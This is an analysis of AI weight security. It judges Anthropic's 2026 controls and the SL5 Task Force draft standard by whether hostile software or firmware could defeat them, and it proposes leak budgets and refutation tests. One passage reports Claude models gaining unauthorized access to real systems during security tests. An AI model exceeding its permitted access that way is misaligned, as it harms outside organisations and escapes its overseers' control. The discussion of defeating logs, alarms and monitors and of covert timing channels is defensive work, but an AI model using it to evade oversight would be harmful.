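Monitoring includes central logs, automated alerts and honeypots, which are decoy systems that no honest user has a reason to touch. An attacker who controls the logging system can delete the evidence. A single setting can also disable both a control and its records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's document, describes an accident at Anthropic that didn't involve weights. For eleven months, one setting turned off the filters for biological weapons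 content on traffic from human-feedback contractors, along with the log of what the filters flagged.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its fixed list of required controls as too rigid, but it kept the ASL-3 label and described ten notable controls. Egress limits, two-party control, allowlisting and monitoring had already appeared in 2025. The others were hardware login keys, approved devices, limits on where weights can be stored, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, separation between networks, and rules that reject requests from unapproved locations.

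Eight of the ten fail in both cases. It is unclear whether the other two, the egress limits and the network separation, would fail, because Anthropic doesn't say what enforces them. Of the eight, hardware login keys come closest to surviving, since nobody can copy one over a network, but hostile software can use an employee's session after the employee logs in.

According to the blogger's review, the August risk report lists the same ten controls and redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The redacted text is unlikely to be favorable, because a caveat normally weakens a claim.

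Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The default block is an improvement because staff now have to allow each exception deliberately, but hostile software could still change the setting.

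Settings can also fail without an attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in another organization's test environment. Anthropic acknowledged relying largely on the environment's configuration.

According to the 2025 report, Anthropic might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and egress limits were a step toward that. Neither 2026 list of ten controls includes an air gap. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's rewritten policy commits it to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. This minimum doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping state attackers.

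### The architecture of the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. Its draft standard lists security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI among those thanked for their contributions. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project describes current best practice at AI developers as falling short of level 5.

The draft adds guidance to 43 controls, nearly all from NIST's catalog, and keeps the catalog's numbering. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings, chips and staff. The standard is still version 0.1, and it was last updated on June 4, 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*).

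The design has two layers. The outer one is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network and runs entirely inside rooms built to the standards for protecting intelligence secrets. Researchers work on this network, and AI models run experiments there in confined environments.

The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which contain the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave is at a single site. Staff must test and sign all code before it enters, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. Results go to the outer network over a rate-limited link.

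Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves air-gapped, but their design lets code and requests in and results out. The enclaves therefore have a network connection, and their isolation needs to be judged separately from the outer network's.

Transfers too large for the capped link travel on encrypted drives, which could make training across several sites very difficult. A full set of training updates has about as many numbers as the model has parameters, so sending one over the capped link would take about as long as stealing the uncompressed weights. The draft suggests, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates on drives once a day. Couriers would then have to make hundreds of trips a year and protect the drives on every trip.

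### The verdicts

The table covers five Anthropic measures and fifteen controls from the SL5 draft. "Firmware" after a group means firmware is the only code the claim relies on. "Unclear" means the wording fits designs from more than one group.

| Control | Claim | What enforces it | What software could change | Group | Host-software case | Firmware case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: egress limits | Weights cannot leave quickly | Not published | The limit, if it is a setting | Unclear | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
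| Anthropic: two-party control | Nobody can get the weights alone | A program that records approvals | The approvals | Software-dependent | Fails | Fails |
| Anthropic: binary allowlisting | Only approved programs run on staff devices | The device's operating system | The list or the check | Software-dependent | Fails | Fails |
| Anthropic: signed commits | Only known developers can change protected code | A signature made on a developer's computer | What the key signs | Software-dependent | Fails | Fails |
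| Anthropic: monitoring | Somebody will notice a theft | Logs and alert programs | The logs and alerts | Software-dependent | Fails | Fails |
| SC-7: no outside connections | Data cannot leave a single-site network by cable | The missing cable | Nothing | Physics-enforced | Holds | Holds |
| SC-15(3): no wireless devices | Machines cannot use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Radios that staff removed or disconnected | Nothing | Physics-enforced | Holds | Holds |
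| SC-7(10): capped outflow | Weights cannot leave an enclave faster than the cap | A limit of unstated design | The cap, if it is a setting | Unclear | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| SC-7(21): enclave boundary | Machines outside the enclave cannot get the weights | Devices that pass code, requests and results | What the enclave's hosts send out | Software-dependent | Fails | Fails |
| CM-7(5): approved software only | Only vetted code runs on enclave hosts | The hosts' operating systems | The list or the check | Software-dependent | Fails | Fails |
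| SC-49: separation from the host | The host cannot read an accelerator's protected memory | A circuit that the accelerator's firmware sets | The firmware's settings | Software-dependent (firmware) | Holds | Fails |
| SC-8(1): encryption between chips | Nobody can read data on the links between accelerators | Encryption inside the accelerators | The firmware that handles the keys | Software-dependent (firmware) | Holds | Fails |
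| SC-28(3): protected keys | Nobody can copy an accelerator's identity key | A key store closed to the host | Firmware, if it can read the store | Hardware-enforced | Holds | Cannot be judged |
| SI-7(15): signed accelerator code | Accelerators run only code that the developer approved | A signature check in the accelerator | The code that the developer's computers submit for signing | Software-dependent | Holds in part | Fails |
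| SC-29: two suppliers | A flaw in one encryption device does not expose traffic between sites | Two devices in series | Their settings, if a computer manages them | Software-dependent | Cannot be judged | Fails |
| PE-19(1): stray signals | Stray signals cannot carry secrets out of the secure area | Shielding and power filters | The signals that machines send | Physics-enforced | Holds in part | Holds in part |
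| SA-4: shielded racks | Radio signals from a rack cannot carry the weights out in a useful time | A metal enclosure | The signals that machines send | Physics-enforced | Holds | Holds |
| AC-3(2): dual authorization | Nobody can use or export the weights alone | An approval program or a split key | The approvals, or the request that people see | Unclear | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| PE-2(3): two people present | Nobody is alone with the machines | Two cleared people in the room | The list of cleared people | Procedure-enforced | Holds | Holds |
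| PE-3(8): entry vestibules | Nobody can enter by following someone else | Interlocking doors run by a computer or guards | The door controller | Unclear | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |

SC-49 is in the software-dependent group, despite the words "hardware-enforced separation" in NIST's title, because the accelerator's firmware can turn that separation off. The control still holds in the host-software case because the draft requires the accelerator, not the host, to decide which memory the host can read.

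The verdict for SC-49 applies to an accelerator that meets the requirement, which a developer may not be able to buy. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't meet it, so their separation fails in both cases. The draft lists whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time as an open question.

SI-7(15) holds only in part, because a signature shows who signed the code, not what the code does. A hostile host can't run its own unsigned program on the accelerator. But if the attacker also controls the computer that builds the developer's programs, the developer may sign a program that already contains hostile code. The draft requires testing before signing, but the attacker also controls the computers that display the test results.

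For SC-29, the draft doesn't specify how staff manage the two encryption devices. If one management program controls both, an attacker who takes over that program may be able to switch off encryption on both devices.

PE-19(1) partly holds, because shielding can contain weights but can't reliably contain a key. For shielded racks, Thiergart and colleagues summarize the NSA specification as 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which overstates what it requires against low-frequency magnetic fields. A purchase contract should state the required attenuation for each frequency and type of field.

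### Reading the result

None of the five Anthropic measures holds in either case. Four are software-dependent and fail, and the egress limits cannot be judged.

Of the fifteen SL5 controls, six are software-dependent, four are physics-enforced, one is hardware-enforced, one is procedure-enforced and three are unclear. In the host-software case, seven controls hold, two hold in part, two fail and four cannot be judged. In the firmware case, four hold, one holds in part, six fail and four cannot be judged.

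The SL5 draft does better partly because it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, which favors walls, shielding and chips. It assumes developers will add most of the controls from existing government standards, and many of those are access rules and logs. A complete SL5 list would therefore have a larger share of failures. Anthropic's measures also protect a working company that serves the public, while the SL5 design is for a network with no outside connection.

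Five controls are rated worse in the firmware case: SC-49, SC-8(1), SC-28(3), SI-7(15) and SC-29. The first four protect the accelerators, and SC-29 protects the links between sites. An attacker who controls firmware could therefore defeat nearly all the protection inside the machines, leaving the barriers around them in place. A developer who adopts the draft should find out how suppliers write, sign and deliver firmware before paying for the protections that depend on it.

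The four controls that hold in both cases are the omitted cables, the omitted radios, the shielded racks and the presence of two people. They block important ways out of an enclave, but none of them limits what leaves over the enclave's own link. That depends on SC-7(10), which can't be judged as written. This is the most important verdict to settle, and a developer could do so by specifying a link whose parts can't carry data faster than a set limit.

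### What the draft leaves open

Neither the draft nor the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, the June 2026 web version of the control, gives a number for the cap. Under the draft, developers are to choose a limit that makes theft infeasible within "acceptable time scales", given the model's size and the expected attackers.

This leaves developers a lot of freedom. A developer with a 2-trillion-parameter model who assumes that a thief would take the full 16-bit weights, and who accepts a delay of 90 days, would set the cap at about 4.1 megabits per second. A more cautious developer who plans for a copy compressed to one bit per parameter, and wants a delay of a year, would set it at about 63,000 bits per second, 65 times lower. Both caps fit the draft's wording, but under the looser one a thief could take the compressed copy in less than six days.

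A single cap for all developers would make little sense, because models differ so much in size. The draft could instead set the minimum time a theft should take and specify how much compression of the weights to assume. Each developer could then calculate its own cap, and an outsider could check the result.

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists other undecided points that affect the verdicts:

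- how much shielding a rack needs
- whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building
- whether encryption can protect long-distance links from state attackers at all
- how to keep a site running when an encryption device fails and blocks all traffic
- whether a company can credibly certify its own secure rooms

The question about long-distance links matters most for the cost of the design. If no encryption is good enough, a developer may have to train each model at a single site or rely on couriers.

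The draft also sets no schedule for testing the cap. NIST's SC-7(10) calls for exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out, but leaves the frequency blank, and the draft doesn't fill it in.

### Why failed controls may still be worth having

The hostile-software assumption describes the end of a successful attack, when the intruder already controls all the software. Attackers usually start with one compromised laptop or stolen password and have to work their way toward the weights. Controls that fail the test can still stop or detect them on the way.

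In the October 2026 theft from Binance, both engineers the attackers deceived had downloaded software the attackers supplied, which a strict allowlist might have blocked. But engineers often need to run new programs, so companies tend to make exceptions for them. Anthropic's 2025 report lists reducing exceptions and bypasses as a next step.

Two-party control helps against a single dishonest employee or stolen account, as long as the approval program works. Rules that reject requests from unapproved locations make a stolen password much less useful to someone outside the company.

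Detection is also useful even if the strongest attackers can evade it. In April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. They didn't reach any weights. According to the blogger's review, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so most of the two weeks passed before Anthropic knew. If a theft of weights over a 1-megabit-per-second link went unnoticed for two weeks, the thief would have about 60 percent of the one-bit copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model. Better alarms could considerably reduce the share taken by any thief who couldn't switch them off.

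An adjustable limit can also prepare a developer for a fixed one. When it announced the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic said that introducing egress limits had forced it to understand how data leaves its systems. A developer needs to know this before it installs a cap that no software can raise, because if the cap is too low, its researchers can't get their results out until someone replaces the equipment.

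## Combining and testing the controls that survive

Even a site with every surviving control in place lets some data out, because it has to send answers and let staff leave. The developer therefore needs to add up all the data that could get out and compare the total with the size of the weights.

### Adding up what can leak

Rinberg and colleagues state the principle behind the sum: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. For a chosen period, the total is:

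leak total = (capped rates × period) + (stray-signal rates × period) + (capacity of carried media × chance that a search misses them)

A hypothetical site holds one copy of a 2-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 servers in shielded racks. Like the data center that Greenblatt sketched for Redwood Research, it has thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, power and data cables. A filter caps its only outgoing link at 100,000 bits per second, enough for about 59,000 tokens of losslessly compressed text per second. Staff shred old drives inside, so none leave. The developer chooses a 90-day period.

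| Route out | What limits it | Most that could leave in 90 days | Share of a one-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing link | The filter | 97 GB | 39% |
| Radio from 1,000 servers | 100 decibels of shielding | 0.14 GB | 0.06% |
| Power line | Filters that leave 10 bits per second | 0.01 GB | 0.004% |
| One memory card | The exit search | 1,000 GB if the search misses it | 400% |

A copy of the weights at one bit per parameter takes up 250 gigabytes, so the link and the stray signals together cannot carry it out in 90 days. But shops have sold fingernail-sized one-terabyte memory cards since 2019, and one card could hold four such copies. Whether this site keeps its weights therefore depends on the exit search.

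Suppose the search misses one card in ten. The formula then adds 100 gigabytes for each attempt, about as much as the link. That average is misleading, because a thief with a card gets either the whole model or nothing. Two separate results are clearer: at most 97 gigabytes can leave without anyone carrying them, and each attempt to smuggle out a card has a 10 percent chance of succeeding and taking the whole model. Halving the cap would not reduce the risk from smuggled cards. Sealing the ports would help much more, because a thief needs about 46 minutes to write the one-bit copy to a card at 90 megabytes per second.

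The 90-day period also needs a justification. The attacker keeps the data already taken, so a theft that continues for 231 days completes the copy. The period should run until something ends the theft or makes it pointless, such as the model's retirement. A quarterly review of the servers' own logs can't be relied on to end the theft, because the attacker can edit the logs.

The margin on the link is also smaller than it looks. If a thief could compress the weights to 0.39 bits per parameter, the whole model would fit in 97 gigabytes. Nobody has published a working frontier model compressed that far, but Brown and colleagues found that larger models in one family, Pythia, were easier to compress. They measured errors in the rebuilt weights, not what the models could still do, so this is only a warning sign. A cautious developer could lower the cap to about 26,000 bits per second, at which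 even a copy at 0.1 bits per parameter would take the full 90 days to send.

### What each control needs

The figures for the invented site are correct only while several other controls work.

| Control | What it needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Capped link | Guarded cabling, with no way around the filter | A 10-gigabit cable could carry 375 GB in five minutes |
| Guarded cabling | Guards who arrive in time | An intruder has hours to connect a bypass |
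| Guards | Alarms that software cannot silence | Nobody goes to look |
| Shielded racks | Closed doors and sound seals | At 60 decibels, radio could carry 1,400 GB in 90 days |
| Exit search | Everyone leaving through the searched door | A thief walks out with a card |

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues takes its alarm response times from the rules for intelligence facilities. Guards have 5 minutes to respond if secrets are stored in the open, and 15 minutes if they are in approved containers. Neither is fast enough once a bypass is working, because a 10-gigabit cable can carry the one-bit copy in 200 seconds, so the alarm has to detect the intruder while they are still connecting the cable.

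If the filter sits inside the secure room, someone who taps the cable outside gets only the capped traffic. Only the few meters between the servers and the filter could then expose the weights at full speed, and guards can protect that stretch much more easily than a cable between buildings.

An alarm can work without software. In a simple design, a steady current runs through a switch on each door. Opening a door or cutting the wire stops the current, which makes a bell ring. Many modern alarms instead report to a computer, where hostile software can falsely show that every door is closed.

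### Finding a shared point of failure

The developer can find controls that could fail together by listing what each one depends on, then what those things depend on, until each chain ends in something that depends on nothing else, such as a wall. Anything that appears under more than one control deserves a closer look. Safety engineers draw these chains as fault trees and look for the smallest combinations of failures that lead to an accident. A component whose failure alone is enough to cause the accident is a single point of failure.

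At the invented site, a fire alarm could weaken several controls at once. It unlocks the doors, empties the rooms where two people should always be present, and sends everyone past guards who have no time to search them. Technicians may leave shielded racks open as they go. If a computer runs the alarm, hostile software can set it off once an accomplice has filled a memory card with weights. The exits must stay unlocked in a fire, but the developer can have them lead to a fenced yard where guards search everyone before they leave. Thiergart and colleagues list shared power, cooling and fire suppression among the open questions in their draft.

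Buying from different suppliers, as the draft requires for encryption devices, prevents some shared failures. But NIST's guidance warns that more variety can add complexity and lead to mistakes.

The 2012 break-in at Y-12, the uranium site in Tennessee, shows how people can overlook a combination of failures even when they know about each one. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment but never assessed the combined effect of the failures, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). They relied on guards to check wherever a device was broken, but the guard company had ended its nightly interior patrols after budget cuts that headquarters justified partly by citing new technology. Guards often learned that a camera was out of service only when they tried to use it. A review two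 months before the break-in found that the site was very likely to detect intruders, but it examined only the alarm system.

A site that holds weights can decide in advance what staff will do when controls stop working. For example, if two controls on the same route are out of order, staff unplug the outgoing link until one is repaired.

### Tests that could prove a verdict wrong

A verdict of "holds" is a prediction, so the developer should write down before each test what result would refute it. These are the results for the invented site.

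| Test | Result that refutes the verdict |
|---|---|
| Drill in which testers control every host | More than 7.6 GB of a dummy file gets out over the link in a week |
| Separate meter on the outgoing line | More than 1.08 GB leaves in a day |
| Measurement of stray signals | A closed rack weakens some frequency by less than the assumed amount |
| Inspection for hidden ports | A working connection to the outside is missing from the approved drawing |
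| Unannounced search drill | Dummy cards get through more often than the assumed one in ten |

In the drill, testers receive the passwords for every server, switch and monitoring system, and in the firmware case they may also install their own firmware. They then try to send a 250-gigabyte dummy file to colleagues outside. The file should consist of random numbers, which can't be compressed and let the colleagues check exactly how much arrived. The best time for the drill is before the real weights reach the site, when Greenblatt would still allow people to move in and out freely. Afterwards, the developer has to replace any device whose firmware the testers changed.

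Nevo proposes a more elaborate exercise, in which US military and intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every quarter using zero-days, break-ins, deception and insiders' credentials. This would test well whether attackers can get in. Giving testers the passwords is a cheaper and stricter way to test a cap, because the result then doesn't depend on their skill at breaking in. They may still overlook a way to get the weights out, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one.

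A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no code, can feed the kind of separate counter that Greenblatt suggested. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya's 2026 research note on how rival countries could check each other's use of AI chips, estimates that taps on the traffic entering and leaving a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price. The counter receives a copy of everything the site sends, so it should stay in a guarded room and have a display but no outgoing connection.

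It should also count every bit. The software monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built took a reading every 15 seconds, and they acknowledge that an adversary could fit traffic between readings. Only their separate alarm on the hourly total would detect that traffic.

Even a perfect meter doesn't count information hidden in the timing of messages. If a hostile sender can choose among 1,000 moments to send each message, each choice conveys about 10 extra bits. At 100 messages a second, that adds 1 percent to the hypothetical site's cap. The filter's physical limit already covers information sent this way, so the meter can serve as a check on the filter but can't replace it.

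To test how well a closed rack blocks stray radio signals, engineers put a transmitter of known power inside and measure what reaches an antenna outside, one frequency at a time. They should repeat the test after any work on the doors, seals or pipes. If the shielding measures slightly below the assumed figure, that figure is wrong, but the weights may still be safe. At the invented site, radio alone could carry out the one-bit copy in 90 days only if the shielding fell below about 67 decibels.

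**Hidden ports.** Unplugging a server's management cable doesn't always disconnect its management controller, because on many servers the controller can share the main network port. Inspectors should open at least one machine of each model and compare it with the maker's drawings. They should also check power meters, cooling units and backup batteries, which often have their own network ports. For critical parts, Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. Checking only a sample can miss a single altered machine.

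In a search drill, an outsider hides a dummy memory card and tries to leave with it. A single successful search is weak evidence that the guards are reliable. If they find the card in all of 30 drills, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in a hundred takes about 300 drills without a miss. The cards also need to vary in type and hiding place, or the guards will learn to find only one kind.

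The drills have to be a surprise. After the Y-12 break-in, federal inspectors prepared a written test for the guards and sent it to the site by encrypted email to have it checked for accuracy. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) reports that the site's main contractor forwarded the test to the guard company, where an officer soon sent it, with the answers, to the shift captains as a study aid. A developer can avoid this by using outside testers and telling only one person at the site, who can step in if an armed guard reacts dangerously.

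Tests should also cover everything a control is supposed to do. Staff at Y-12 had checked only that their security devices sent a signal. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, one device had a broken feature that would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone if it had been working.

### When to sort the controls again

A test result applies to the site as it was on the day of the test. The developer should sort the affected controls again and recalculate the leak total after any of these changes:

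- somebody replaces or repairs a filter, cable, lock, shield or network device
- a device receives new firmware, or turns out to accept updates
- a smaller model moves into the enclave, or another site receives a copy of the weights
- researchers publish a better way to compress weights or a faster covert channel
- someone breaks a cipher or signature that a control relies on
- the site changes its guard company or exempts anyone from searches

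Some of these changes happen outside the site, so somebody has to follow the research. For instance, better compression can make a cap too high even if nobody changes the link.

### Harms that the surviving controls leave open

An attacker who can't steal the weights may still be able to use the model on the developer's own chips. Hostile software could give it tasks and send the answers out among the legitimate ones. Using 1 percent of the hypothetical site's link capacity, the attacker could receive about 51 million tokens a day, or about 500 short books. Greenblatt considered this much less bad than losing the weights, though still potentially a huge problem. The developer can at least stop this misuse by shutting down the machines.

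Sabotage doesn't require an outgoing link. Malicious code that arrives with an update could delete the weights, spoil a training run or give the model a hidden flaw. The draft standard is meant to protect models from tampering and disruption as well as theft, but a cap on outgoing data helps only against theft. Offline backups help against deletion, but they are less useful against a subtle change that nobody notices until the backups contain it too.

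Distillation, training one model on another's answers, doesn't require a break-in either. In September 2026, US agencies warned that six AI companies based in China had used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A cap limits the total number of answers, whether they go to imitators or customers, but the invented site could still send out about 460 billion compressed tokens over 90 days. Leaving out the model's reasoning saves capacity on the link and also gives an imitator less to learn from.

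The largest gap in these controls is the protection of small secrets. A ten-page description of a new training method is about 30 kilobytes of plain text and could leave over the invented site's link in 2.4 seconds. Such methods are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The specialists they consulted thought that even weak attackers could plausibly get such secrets from people, including through casual conversations and conference talks.

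The main proposed defense is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. This interferes with daily work more than locking up files does, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another. A developer may therefore protect its weights very well while a rival learns how to train a similar model.

### Whether the surviving controls are enough

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, argued in a February 2024 talk that protecting weights from top state attackers would take perhaps five years and some new engineering, such as security chips designed for data centers, but no new fundamental science. He guessed it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget and doubted that companies had enough reason to pay.

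A former practitioner of formal security is much more pessimistic, and thinks that even the measures RAND describes could not reliably protect a file in use for two years against a state's top spies, and that companies would never adopt them anyway. Clients used to ask for a high level of assurance, then refuse when they heard what it required. They would usually choose a much weaker substitute and call it equivalent.

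For theft over a network, Ladish's view has better engineering support, because filters, concrete walls and metal enclosures are old technology and their limits can be calculated. RAND's 2026 study of inference sites reached a similar view. The bleaker view is stronger for theft by people who smuggle cards out. If an exit search misses one card in ten, five independent attempts have a 41 percent chance of getting at least one card out. Catching a courier would put the site on alert, but a state can wait and try again.

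Adoption so far supports the pessimistic view, since none of the Anthropic measures sorted earlier clearly survives hostile software. Nevo argues that competition won't fix this because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind its rivals. Nevo expects full-scale secure data centers to need tens of billions of dollars and government help.

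The strongest reason to expect a change is that isolation may cost the business less. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, and they expect such models to be worth more for internal research than for sale. A developer in that position could keep its best model on an isolated site, sell access to a weaker one, and still keep most of the best model's value.

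Weak substitutes would still be a danger, but outsiders would be much more likely to notice them if companies published their caps and drill results.
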